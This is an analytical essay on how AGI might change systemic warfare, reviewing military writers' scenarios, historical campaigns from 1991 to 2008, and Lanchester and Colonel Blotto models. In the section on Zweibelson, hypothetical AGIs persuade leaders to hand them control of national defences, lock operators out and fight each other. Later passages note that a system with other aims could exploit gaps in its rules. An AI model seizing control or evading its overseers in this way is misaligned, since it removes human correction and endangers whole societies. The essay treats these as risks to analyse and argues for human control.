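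Rong and Hu ask whether AGI could make war disappear. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will. Rong and Hu agree that an AGI that gathered better intelligence and made more accurate predictions would reduce such mistakes, but they give several reasons why war would continue. Some wars have other causes. AGI is also opaque and unpredictable, and nobody has experience of using it in war, so it would create a new "artificial intelligence fog" for commanders. Leaders who trusted its predictions might become overconfident and gamble. If attack is easier than defence, striking first also becomes tempting, which a later section discusses.

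These effects could easily work against each other. AGI could prevent a war if two governments' systems both correctly estimated that an invasion would fail, and neither attacked. But one government might be unable to tell how good the other's AGI is. Rong and Hu think states would tend to overestimate an enemy's AGI because they have so little experience to judge it by. Better information about tanks and missiles would not help much if the main uncertainty were about the AGI.

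Rong and Hu also describe a dilemma over who should have the authority to fire. AGI loses much of its value as a deterrent if people keep that authority, but handing it over lets machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. They ask whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves, and conclude that AI must remain under human control. One of their reasons is that people might misuse AI in a moment of passion, which the article's English translator found an odd argument for leaving people in charge. A more persuasive reason is that AI learns from people and inherits their biases, so someone has to check it.

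The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less dramatic idea. Western analysts have sometimes mistaken Chinese plans to spread ordinary AI through the economy for plans to build AGI. The translator argues that Rong and Hu do mean AGI, because their article spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI" throughout. The editor's afterword returns to the ambiguous Chinese term.

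The translator also found no visible follow-up. In 2025 and 2026, Chinese military writing on AI turned to practical matters such as buying systems and using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The article therefore shows that senior people in Chinese military education had thought about AGI, including the danger of losing control of it, but not that the PLA has adopted their views or is planning for AGI.

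### Rival AGIs and phantasmal war

Zweibelson borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, with control over all of civilization. A singleton could be a government, but Zweibelson is mainly interested in a superintelligent AI. In *The Singleton Paradox* he argues that such an AI might end war among people, or might start a catastrophic war to stop any rival from emerging.

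*War Becoming Phantasmal* (Zweibelson, 2024) describes conflict that people might be unable to understand or even detect. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) develops this idea into a war on a society's shared sense of what is real. An AGI could flood a country with convincing fakes, collapse its markets and paralyse its infrastructure until people no longer knew what was happening or whom to obey. The country's soldiers would never leave their barracks to fight. This is an extreme form of systemic warfare, in which the targets are the shared beliefs that hold a society together rather than its radars and command posts.

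In one of Zweibelson's scenarios, the American AGI persuades leaders that only it can protect them, and takes control of all U.S. defences in May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI decides that this is almost certainly a threat and attacks. The two systems destroy each other, along with nearly all advanced technology, and no one is sure who won. In another scenario, China prepares to seize Taiwan, and 80 percent of the Taiwanese public suddenly stop wanting to resist. Russia, which is falling behind in AI, then sets off four nuclear devices in low orbit, and every satellite is lost. The United States and its allies build a defence network run by AI and promise that people will control it, but a week later its operators are locked out.

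The first scenario shows that a disaster could happen without either AGI being malicious, since each might be defending its country against a real danger from the other. Zweibelson also compares AGI with nuclear weapons, which can't choose a new purpose for themselves. An AGI might, so a government that fielded one would have to worry about its own weapon as well as the enemy's.

Zweibelson's terms are less consistent. Bostrom calls a singleton "a set with only one member", but Zweibelson writes of wars between national singletons. Two rivals that can destroy each other are not singletons in Bostrom's sense, because neither controls the whole. It would be clearer to call them rival AGIs, each trying to become a singleton.

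Phantasmal war is also very hard to test. If people couldn't notice such a war, an ordinary day would look the same whether or not one was under way. The Taiwan scenario avoids this problem because outsiders find a clue. The 20 percent who still want to resist seem to be people who either don't use certain social media or have little access to computers. Researchers could look for a similar pattern in a real crisis.

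Zweibelson's dates also show why scenarios are poor forecasts. In 2023 he suggested that such systems might be decades away. By February 2026 he expected AGI within a decade and set both of his scenarios around 2030. AI had improved greatly by then, so he had good reason to revise his estimate, but the scenarios are not evidence for the new date.

### Planning that never stops

Jani Liikola and Petteri Blomvall, a lieutenant colonel and a commander who write from a Finnish perspective, assume teams of AI agents rather than AGI in *Beyond Linear Planning* (2025). They want to replace the planning process of fixed steps with planning that continues throughout a war, which offers an alternative to Lacey's single, final order. A planning team might have four people and two AI agents, or three of each. The agents would keep producing possible enemy actions, from the probable to the far-fetched,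 and would challenge the human planners' assumptions.

This would change how a force attacks an enemy's operational system. Planners have traditionally looked for a "centre of gravity", a critical point whose loss would make the whole system collapse. Liikola and Blomvall object that such points move. If an army bombs the main supply depot and the enemy spreads its stocks among fifty barns, the trucks may become the new weak point, and later perhaps the drivers. Agents could keep identifying new weak points as the enemy adapts.

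They use Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea to illustrate what such a team might notice. Soldiers without insignia took the regional parliament, and Russia denied they were its troops. Western governments and news organizations struggled to name what was happening, and a rigged referendum took place within 19 days. Liikola and Blomvall suggest that AI agents might have recognized the operation as a possible military attack. That is plausible, since an agent could have kept considering the unlikely explanation. But it would probably have kept considering many false ones too, and someone would have had to choose between them.

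Liikola and Blomvall cite an experiment on emergency response in which mixed teams of people and AI had better shared awareness and worked more efficiently than all-human teams, but felt that they shared less understanding. Emergency responders usually don't face an opponent trying to deceive them, so the experiment only modestly supports using such teams in war. Liikola and Blomvall themselves warn that AI brings new weaknesses, including exposure to cyberattacks, decisions that are hard to explain and dependence on data that an enemy can manipulate.

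Liikola and Blomvall want both objectives and plans to change. This would help a force that finds a better way to end a war, but it makes the people on the team more important, since someone has to decide whether a new objective still serves the government's purpose.

### Does speed decide?

Lacey argues that a force that waits for human approval will act later than one that doesn't, and that in an AGI war this delay will be fatal. He is right about the delay, but how much it matters depends on which other parts of the war are slow.

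Suppose an officer takes two minutes to approve the use of a weapon. If a missile is one minute away, it will hit the defenders before they get approval to shoot it down. But suppose drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour must travel 100 kilometres to their targets. The flight takes 40 minutes, so waiting on the ground for approval lengthens the attack to 42 minutes. The officer could avoid this delay by approving the targets while the drones are in the air. A machine that decides in a microsecond would save at most two minutes, because most of the attack is spent flying.

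Lacey could reply that the number of decisions matters more than how long each one takes. If a battle produced 1,000 decisions a minute and each took an officer two minutes, a force would need 2,000 officers working at once. This is a serious objection to having people approve every shot, but a weaker one to having them set limits in advance and make a few large decisions themselves, such as whether to give up the Taiwan Strait. Moving forces between regions takes hours or days, which leaves time to ask someone.

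Historical cases also only partly support Lacey. Liikola and Blomvall note that Argentina surprised Britain in the Falklands in 1982, and Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973. Britain and Israel both adapted and recovered. Lacey might answer that AGI would leave no time for recovery, but his scenario already assumes this.

The recent war in Iran is a closer test. Lacey uses the number of American strikes there, which a later section examines, as evidence of what AI-assisted targeting can already do. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed in the same war even with the help of AI. Both can be right, because a force can hit targets faster without getting closer to its political aim, which makes the speed of strikes a poor measure of success. Neither side had AGI, so the war can't show what AGI would achieve.

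According to StrategyPage, King rules out a command system with no person on the loop, because humans will always make the final decision. This claim is almost the opposite of Lacey's and just as absolute. Governments could build such a system but might not trust it, though Lacey's argument suggests that fear of a faster enemy would push them towards it.

### Can anyone write a complete intent?

The U.S. Army wants a commander's intent to fit in a brief paragraph. Lacey expects one written for AGI to be thousands of times longer, because the AGI would follow it "ruthlessly and without moral or humane considerations". Planners would have to write down every restraint they wanted, whereas earlier war plans could leave much unsaid because governments trusted human commanders to supply moral judgement.

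A document of that size would be hard for anyone to check. At two minutes a page, reading 20,000 pages would take about 667 hours, or 83 eight-hour days. Contradictions are a worse problem, because 1,000 rules would form 499,500 pairs that might conflict, and some conflicts appear only when three or more rules apply at once. AI could do much of the checking, but then the officers would be relying on one AI to confirm that they had instructed another correctly. They would also have to repeat the work whenever the plan changed.

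Even a consistent set of rules can fail to protect people. In Zweibelson's first scenario, Western governments adopt a rule that no AGI may harm a human being. The two AGIs fight without directly harming anyone, but they destroy the technology on which everyone depends. The governments could extend the rule to cover power stations, but they would also have to think of water, medicine, banking and anything else they had left out.

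Lacey's account is puzzling because an AGI that can do every cognitive task as well as a person should be able to work out that no sane commander wants a victory that starves the country. Such a system might need only a paragraph of instructions, as Sherman did. But a system can understand what a commander wants without being disposed to do it. A long list of rules would help a system that was strongly disposed to obey but understood the commander's purpose poorly. If the system understood the purpose perfectly but had other aims, the list might only help it find the gaps. Lacey mentions alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend, mostly as something to assume or to solve by careful drafting.

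Governments also change their aims during wars, as they lose allies, receive peace offers or discover that a war takes more lives and money than they expected. Lacey does not describe how a government would order a ceasefire once it had given its last order. The document could include conditions for stopping, but the people writing it would have to foresee what the enemy might offer. Liikola and Blomvall's approach has a clear advantage here, because people are still on the team when the offer arrives.

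### Broken links and changing software

Lacey expects the enemy to attack communications, so some of his command agents travel with the swarms. A swarm that has lost contact can still divide its remaining drones among its targets, but the higher agents cannot send it reinforcements, override its mistakes or tell it that the government has agreed to stop fighting. Zweibelson's second scenario, in which the world loses all its satellites, would leave many swarms in this position at once.

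An isolated swarm has to rely on its understanding of its commander's intent, much as a cut-off officer does under mission command. A later section examines RAND's case for mission command. Giving the swarm more freedom helps it adapt but also lets it do more damage when its information is outdated. Designers could make it stop attacking after an hour without contact, but the enemy would then know that an hour of jamming was enough to stop it.

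Self-revision makes all of this harder to control. Suppose a system revises itself once a minute for a day, and each revision has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving its aims intact. The chance that its aims survive all 1,440 revisions is 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 24 percent. This assumes that the revisions are independent and that nothing corrects an error. A system that checked each new version against the original intent might do far better, provided that the revisions did not also change how it checks.

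A system also needs a measure of success to improve. If it counts destroyed targets, it may become very good at destroying decoys, and the enemy will deploy more of them. Lacey describes systems becoming ten times better at fighting but does not say what they would count as success.

Nor could anyone properly test the revised versions before using them in combat. Scale AI, which is enthusiastic about military agents, insists that commanders must not delegate authority to a "black box" without good reason to think it robust, predictable and aligned. A staff might have such reasons for the version it tested before the war, but revised versions would have replaced it by the evening of the first day.

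### What Lacey concedes

Lacey qualifies his argument towards the end of the essay. He writes that AGI systems might prove brittle and collapse when faced with something outside their training data. Both sides might run out of drones and missiles before either had won, or the loser might refuse to accept defeat. The war would then return to soldiers on the ground, because defending and keeping territory requires occupying it. He therefore still wants a large, well-trained human force.

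These concessions weaken his claim that any military with people on the loop will lose. If a war can continue after the opening strikes, a cautious side might lose the first day and still win the war. The possibility of brittleness matters even more, because an enemy who knows that an AGI fails in unfamiliar situations will try to create such situations. If that works, officers who have been watching the battle can step in, but a side that has removed its officers from the loop would have to find people who understood the battle while it was already losing.

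The claim does hold for exchanges that last seconds, such as missile defence or an attack on a computer network, where a machine with authority to act will usually beat one that has to wait for permission. Lacey's scenario gives good reason to decide before a war what a machine may do without permission, but much less reason to let the same machine decide when to give up a region or whether to keep fighting.

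## Earlier attempts to plan war against systems, 1991 to 2008

Between 1991 and 2008, American and Israeli planners tried to defeat enemies by treating them as systems, using human staffs and ordinary computers. Their record shows how such a concept fails in use better than a written scenario does, because their opponents did things the planners had not expected. It is less useful for explaining why a concept failed, because each war happened only once and the concept was one of several things that might have decided the outcome.

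### The five rings and the Gulf War

John Warden, a U.S. Air Force colonel, devised the best-known American theory of the enemy as a system. His model of five rings can describe a state, a guerrilla movement or a drug cartel. Leaders and their communications are at the centre. The "organic essentials", such as electricity and oil, form the next ring, followed by infrastructure such as roads and railways, then the population. The armed forces form the outer ring. Each part is also a system with its own rings, so a planner can analyse an army in the same way.

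Warden considered the centre most important because only leaders can decide to give in. An attacker should strike them or their communications, or damage the next rings until the leaders make concessions or can no longer act. Warden called the second outcome strategic paralysis. He summed up his reasoning in an equation:

physical strength × morale = outcome

If physical strength falls close to zero, so does the outcome, however high morale is. Warden wanted to attack the physical side because he thought planners could, in principle, know and predict it completely, while people are unpredictable. But his theory still depends on predicting people, since planners have to judge what a leader will do after losing the power stations.

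Warden also wanted to hit all the vital targets at nearly the same time. He estimated that a state has a few hundred of them, with about ten aim points each, so 300 targets would have about 3,000 aim points. An air force that destroys two targets a day would need 150 days to destroy all 300, during which the enemy could repair the damage and move its defences. If the air force hits most of the targets in the first few days, repair crews can't keep up.

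Warden's plan for Iraq, Instant Thunder, became part of the 1991 air campaign. Coalition aircraft attacked for 39 days before ground forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), by a team of civilian and military analysts, counted more than 42,000 strikes on ground targets and concluded that the air campaign had largely made the victory possible. The analysts were much less sure what the bombing had done to Iraq as a system. They had no access to Iraqi records and called much of the effect on the regime and its military "opaque".

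The survey separates two causal links, one from a bomb to physical damage and the other from that damage to the purpose of the attack. A bomb that killed Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, would have completed the first link, but a successor with the same aims might have taken over at once, or Iraqis might have fought harder for a martyr. Warden's theory depends on the second link, which is harder to check.

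The physical side of an enemy may be knowable in theory, but aerial photographs can lead analysts to underestimate or overestimate damage. Bombs designed to pierce concrete often left only a small hole in an aircraft bunker while wrecking the inside, so analysts tended to report slight damage. Allied analysts had made the opposite mistake in 1944, after a series of American raids on German fighter factories damaged or destroyed 75 percent of the buildings. They estimated March output at 655 single-engine fighters, but it was 1,581 because most of the machine tools had survived inside the ruined buildings.

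It is impossible to tell from the campaign how much Warden's theory contributed to the victory, because the coalition attacked all kinds of targets, including the troops in Kuwait. The circumstances also favoured aircraft. *Air Power--No Magic Bullet*, a Los Angeles Times commentary on the survey, noted that large fixed targets in open desert are far easier to attack than mobile launchers in mountains and forests. *Surveying Gulf War Airpower* (1993), an article in a U.S. military journal, concluded that assessments of strategic effect were still difficult and subjective. The theory still remained influential. A critic in War on the Rocks argues that it led the Air Force to hope for one decisive blow and neglect long campaigns against supply lines, which have a better record.

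### Millennium Challenge 2002

American planners then broadened the idea into effects-based operations. These start from the change a commander wants in the enemy's behaviour and work back to the actions that might cause it, which can include diplomacy and economic pressure as well as bombing. U.S. Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that tested new concepts, tried this approach in the summer of 2002 in an exercise set in 2007. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 participants.

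The American side, Blue, had an "operational net assessment", a study and database that described the enemy as a system of systems. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, said afterwards in the briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) that people had compiled it by hand and still lacked the software to make predictions from it.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, Red. According to Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, Blue opened with an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He launched missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships and sent in speedboats full of explosives. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper estimated that it took five or ten minutes.

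Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, complained that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed so that Blue could continue. An error in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. But when a retired naval officer removed every hit by such missiles, the losses fell by only one ship, a cruiser.

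Blue had been warned, in an assessment dated 15 July, that Red's flights over water looked like training for a near-simultaneous missile attack on a valuable American ship. On 26 July Red rehearsed the attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. The database also described how Van Riper sent sensitive messages by courier and gave broad orders to officers who had known one another for years, while control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. Exercise staff still assumed that if Blue destroyed certain communications nodes, Red would switch to telephones that Blue could intercept.

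From 29 July, the controllers increasingly decided results in advance. They made Red expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them. When Blue could not gather enough force to attack four islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find Red's commander, so the controllers supplied his location each day until a raid killed him on schedule.

Kernan defended the constraints as normal in an experiment, particularly one with real troops who were available only briefly. Zenko warns that most popular accounts rely on Van Riper, who had distrusted the concepts from the beginning. But the command's own final report, which Zenko quotes, states that scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that wargaming teachers had used the exercise for years as an example of how not to run a game. Anderson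 had been on the Red team. The Pentagon took eleven years to release part of Van Riper's report, according to *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (National Security Archive, 2024).

The exercise is poor evidence that attacking a system cannot work, because Blue hardly seems to have tried it. Van Riper saw Blue reject every offer to talk, and saw it bomb airfields, ports and troops over a wide area with no sign that it was choosing key links. The exercise is better evidence of how an organization treats a concept it already favours. In a similar exercise the year before, controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue had never located them. The command then told Congress that this earlier exercise had supported effects-based operations. It was more cautious in 2002, when Kernan said that the concept was sound but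 not yet ready to go forward.

### Israel's design method and the 2006 war

Shimon Naveh, a retired Israeli brigadier general, thought that staffs often began planning before they understood the problem. At his Operational Theory Research Institute he developed systemic operational design, in which a commander and a small group discuss the enemy, their own side and the wider setting as one changing system. They form an idea of how the system works, design an operation that will partly test this idea, and revise both as the enemy responds. Naveh took much of his vocabulary from architecture and French philosophy. His method is closer to a way of asking questions than to a theory of targeting, because it has no fixed list of targets like Warden's rings.

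In 2006 the Israeli military adopted a doctrine that mixed Naveh's language with American effects-based ideas. That July, Hezbollah, an armed movement in Lebanon, captured two Israeli soldiers in a raid across the border. Israel responded mainly from the air and sent in large ground forces only late in the war. Hezbollah was still firing rockets when the fighting stopped after 34 days.

In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, James Mattis (2008), a U.S. Marine general, used the war to warn American planners. He cited a U.S. Army study by Matt Matthews, which found that some Israeli officers had expected precise air attacks to immobilize the enemy completely, so that Israel would need few or no ground troops. An Israeli general quoted in the study called the doctrine "a completely mistaken concept". This criticism is plausible because small teams that have their own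 rockets and can fight without orders offer few nodes whose loss would paralyse them.

The study also blamed the doctrine's language, which thousands of officers could not understand. Orders were so imprecise that commanders interpreted them differently. A third explanation is poor training, as many Israeli ground units had spent years policing the Palestinian territories and had little recent practice in large battles. A fourth is political direction. The Winograd Commission, Israel's official inquiry, criticized the prime minister, the defence minister and the military chief of staff for going to war without a detailed plan and with aims that force was unlikely to achieve.

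These explanations overlap, because officers who expect air power to win have less reason to train for a ground war, and vague political aims lead to vague orders. Separating their effects would take a comparison with another war, such as one in which a well-trained army fought with the same doctrine or the same army fought with plain orders. The timing counts against blaming the doctrine alone, since the army had used it for only a few months, while its training had been declining for years. The war is even weaker evidence about Naveh's method, because the failure of an air campaign does not show whether the discussions he recommended help commanders understand an enemy.

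### Mattis's objections and greater intelligence

By 2008 Mattis led U.S. Joint Forces Command, which had run Millennium Challenge. He ordered its staff to stop using effects-based operations, operational net assessment and related terms at once. The order covered the command's training and doctrine work but did not cover NATO's version of the concept. Mattis kept some of the methods, accepting that planners could analyse nodes in "closed systems" such as power grids and railways, where they can measure the effects of an attack.

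Supporters replied that Mattis had described a bad version of the idea. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argued that the original concept neither required perfect intelligence nor discouraged initiative. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* reported airmen's view that the concept had proved itself in Iraq in 1991, Kosovo in 1999 and Afghanistan in 2001. Mattis cited Iraq in 1991 and Kosovo as cases where precision strikes alone had failed. These views are partly compatible, because bombing can contribute a great deal to a victory that it could not achieve alone.

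Mattis objected mainly that nobody can accurately predict how a leadership or a society will react, because people have free will and imagination. Suppose planners see a 95 percent chance that bombing will cut off the enemy's electricity, a 70 percent chance that this will cripple its communications, and a 20 percent chance that its leader will then give in. The plan has about a 13 percent chance of working (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.20). Even if a much more intelligent planner made the first two steps certain, the plan would have only a 20 percent chance of working. To do better, the planner would have to understand the leader well enough to find a different kind of pressure or a demand the leader is more likely to accept.

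Greater intelligence might help with that, but only up to a point. In Millennium Challenge, Van Riper hid his plans from the ambassador who played Red's political leader, and the ambassador hid his real aims from Van Riper. An AI that understood one of them perfectly could still have misjudged Red. Zweibelson adds that complex systems produce results that nobody can find by examining the parts, as when steam power led people to invent time zones. The next section covers the mathematical limits of such predictions.

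Mattis's objection is strongest against plans that need certainty. If an AI had estimated only a 40 percent chance that Red would attack first, Blue would still have had good reason to move its carrier. Greater intelligence would therefore weaken this objection but not remove it.

A capable AI could do more about the demand for information. Mattis complained that effects-based planning required an unattainable knowledge of the enemy and gave American headquarters a "counterproductive information appetite". Part of the trouble in 2002 was that Blue did not use the information it had. A capable AI could have read the whole database overnight and connected the July warning with the rehearsal, though officers would still have had to believe it. But no system, however intelligent, could read a message that a courier carried by hand and no sensor detected. *The US Military Rigged a War Game*, a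 commentary on the exercise, compares the Pentagon's current effort to link its forces with the help of AI to the net assessment that Van Riper defeated. The ambitions are similar, but today's software can do much of the reading that Kernan's staff had to do themselves.

It is harder to judge whether AI would reduce false precision. Mattis thought the term "effects-based" itself made war seem more predictable than it is, and he rejected an "algebraic approach" to measuring effects. A good AI could give ranges instead of single figures and label its guesses. But the controllers who declared 21 hidden missiles destroyed were intelligent enough, and they did so while running an exercise for a command that wanted its concept to succeed. Commanders with the same wish could keep asking an AI until it gave a number they liked.

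The complaint about confusing language would be the easiest to address. An AI could rewrite a complicated design as plain orders and check whether every commander understood them the same way. That would have helped the Israeli army in 2006, but the army would still have lacked clear aims from the government.

Mattis also objected that effects-based planning put staffs in charge and led headquarters to micromanage. Greater intelligence would not resolve this objection, because it concerns who is allowed to decide. A headquarters that could plan every unit's movements might be more tempted to do so, although the same software could instead help a junior officer who had lost contact with headquarters, as in proposals for mosaic warfare. Van Riper wanted to be "in command and out of control", and arranged for Red to keep fighting after Blue had destroyed Red's radios. Even a brilliant central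 AI planner would have struggled to get orders to Red's units without them.

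## Mathematical models of systems at war

The outcomes of the campaigns of 1991 to 2008 depended on both the planners' mistakes and the enemy's choices, so it is hard to tell how much a more intelligent planner could have achieved. A mathematical model can separate the two, because its designer can assume a perfect planner and work out what would still limit the force. The answer is certain if the assumptions hold, but no one can prove mathematically that they hold in a real war.

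RAND's January 2026 report on future warfare comes close to modelling AGI in this way. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report's seven analysts asked how war would change if human brainpower were no longer a bottleneck. They examined four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They expect large numbers of cheap machines to gain an edge over small numbers of expensive ones, hiders to keep up with finders, mission command to remain desirable, and cyber defenders to gain in the long term. RAND calls this a preliminary assessment.

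### Quantity and quality

The case for quantity relies on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose one side has A aircraft and the other has B. Each aircraft on the first side destroys a enemy aircraft per minute, and each on the second side destroys b. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dB = bB/aA, which rearranges to aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

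aA² − bB² = constant

Lanchester's square law defines a side's strength as its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also loses a smaller share of its strength with each aircraft it loses.

In RAND's example, 300 excellent autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone, so the two strengths are:

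fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win. The difference between the two strengths never changes, so when the last fighter is destroyed, √(902,500 − 810,000), or about 304, drones are left. The winning side has lost 646 aircraft to destroy 300, which is tolerable only if its aircraft are cheap and carry no pilots.

ScienceBlog writes that the swarm wins "every time". That is true of the equations, which don't include chance, but the margin is small. The fighters would win if each were 10.1 times as lethal as a drone instead of nine times.

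RAND's analysts took the ninefold figure from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D. They suggest that no one could have a much larger advantage over a sophisticated enemy. One pair of aircraft is a weak basis for such a limit, and an AGI that designed weapons might exceed it. Even so, under the square law, a side with a tenth of the enemy's numbers would need a hundred times the lethality to break even.

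The law holds only if every aircraft can reach every enemy aircraft, each switches to a new target as soon as the old one falls, and none retreats, hides or runs out of missiles. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* adds that the equations assume continuous fire, and that massing more forces helps only until there is no room for another unit to move and shoot.

Small changes to these conditions can reverse the result. If the drones arrive in two waves of 475, the first wave reduces the fighters from 300 to about 255 and the second reduces them to about 200, so the fighters win. They also win if the battle breaks up into duels. The fighters then destroy nine drones for each fighter they lose, so destroying all 950 drones costs about 106 fighters and leaves 194. In duels, a side's strength is its lethality multiplied by its numbers, rather than by the square of its numbers, so the fighters'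 strength is 9 × 300 = 2,700 and the drones' is 950.

Lanchester's laws give systemic warfare a precise meaning. Drones that share data can arrive together, divide up the targets and stop shooting at wrecks, so something like the square law applies to them. If the enemy jams their links, they may arrive in separate groups or fight alone. The same 950 drones then lose, because the jamming has removed their advantage of numbers without destroying any of them.

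Limited ammunition helps the larger force. If each fighter carries four missiles and half of them hit, the 300 fighters can destroy at most 600 drones before they have to rearm, however good their software is. But the larger force's 950 aircraft are an easy target on the ground if they share a few airfields. RAND recommends that the United States explore cheap uncrewed aircraft that don't need runways.

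Whether quantity wins depends heavily on price. RAND's analysts estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The robotic fighter needs no cockpit, life support or ejection seat, and an air force could store it for years like a missile without training a pilot. At that ratio, the price of 300 J-20s would buy 1,410 robotic fighters. If each J-20 were nine times as lethal, the robotic fighters would win easily, with about 1,085 left. If their price doubled, the same money would buy only 705, and they would lose. The two sides would be evenly matched at a price ratio of three, the square root of nine.

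Military aircraft have long been getting more expensive. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* quotes Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller, who wrote in 2004 that one might have expected computer-aided design and better production to hold fighter costs down, but they had not. CSIS puts this down partly to mergers among defence companies, contracts that reimburse a company's costs, and the way the Pentagon sets requirements. The Pentagon now hopes to break the pattern with thousands of cheaper uncrewed aircraft. But better design software alone would not stop officials from asking for more features, and RAND's analysts warn against loading every robot with expensive equipment.

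### Dividing a force among battlefields

Lanchester's equations describe one battle, but a commander usually has to divide a force among several. The classic model of this problem is the Colonel Blotto game, which the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921. *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a RAND memorandum, describes Blotto and an enemy, each with a fixed number of units, attacking a set of hills at the same moment. In the usual version, whoever sends more units to a hill takes it, and neither side sees the other's choice in advance.

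In *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) used the game to test part of the case for mosaic warfare. One player had small units that could go anywhere, while the other had a monolithic force that could move only in large blocks.

In a small example, two commanders fight over three battlefields, and the side that takes two of them wins. The mosaic commander has six single units and the monolithic commander has two blocks of three, so their total strength is equal. The mosaic commander sends four units to field 1 and one to each of the others. The monolithic commander puts the two blocks on separate fields.

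| Monolithic placement | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | Mosaic, 4 to 3 | Monolithic, 3 to 1 | Mosaic, 1 to 0 | Mosaic |
| 3, 0, 3 | Mosaic, 4 to 3 | Mosaic, 1 to 0 | Monolithic, 3 to 1 | Mosaic |
| 0, 3, 3 | Mosaic, 4 to 0 | Monolithic, 3 to 1 | Monolithic, 3 to 1 | Monolithic |

The mosaic force wins two of the three fields. If the monolithic commander put both blocks on one field, the mosaic force would still win the other two.

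The advantage comes from how the mosaic commander uses the small units. Placing two on each field would lose whenever the enemy puts its blocks on separate fields, since each block would beat the two units facing it. The mosaic commander also has to be unpredictable. If the enemy knows that the group of four always goes to field 1, it will leave that field empty and take the other two. A commander who picks the field for the group of four at random wins two times in three on average, even against an opponent who knows the method. If the enemy also chooses at random, an AGI could not improve on this by reasoning about where the blocks will go.

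Grana and colleagues found that the mosaic advantage shrinks as forces grow. A block of three units is half of a two-block force but a twentieth of a twenty-block force, so a commander with twenty blocks can divide them almost as finely as one with sixty single units. An earlier paper on the same kind of game, RAND's *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2020), likewise found that splitting a force generally helps most when resources are scarce and the enemy's force comes in large blocks. This makes it harder to use the game to justify enormous swarms, because the advantage of small units is clearest when there are few of them.

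There are two exceptions, one of which concerns random breakdowns. If every platform has a 20 percent chance of failing, both forces in the example lose 20 percent of their strength on average, and Grana and colleagues found that this loss is the main effect. But the monolithic force has a 4 percent chance of losing both its blocks, while the mosaic force has less than a one in ten thousand chance of losing all six of its single units. A small mosaic force can therefore tolerate a higher failure rate.

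The other exception is when battlefields need different capabilities, in which case the mosaic advantage persists however large the forces are. If one field needs radar and another needs missiles, a commander whose destroyers carry both must send both to each field, while a commander with separate radar and missile vessels can send each where it is useful. This is probably closer to real war than a game with identical units, but the vast majority of work on Blotto games has only one type of resource, according to *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games* (2025).

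The game also applies to the timing of deployment. Lacey's scenario of an AGI war requires millions of drones in place on the first day. In a two-stage version of the game in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a player can commit part of a force early, in the opponent's view, and the rest later. Each unit committed early is worth less because the opponent can plan around it. A side that positions its swarms early might reduce this loss by hiding them, so the value of having many drones depends partly on deception.

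According to *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025), even this simplified game is still largely unsolved when units are indivisible, as ships and drones are. A stronger AI might well solve it, but the solution would not account for repairs, ammunition running out or changes in which positions each side values. Grana and colleagues want future versions to include real kill chains, sensors that can work repeatedly and weapons with limited ammunition.

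### Kill chains and cyberattack

The Blotto game treats a unit's arrival as enough. In fact, a unit contributes only if the rest of its kill chain works. The six steps that American planners count have five links between them, and all five have to hold. If each link works 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only 59 percent of the time:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Now give each link two independent routes, such as a satellite and a relay drone. A link fails only if both routes fail, which happens 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The chain then works about 95 percent of the time:

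(1 − 0.1²)⁵ = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

Redundancy also reduces the effect of an attack. In the chain without spare routes, if an enemy jams one link so that it works only 10 percent of the time, the chain's success rate falls from 59 percent to less than 7 percent. If each link has two routes and the enemy jams one route of one link to the same degree, the chain still works 87 percent of the time.

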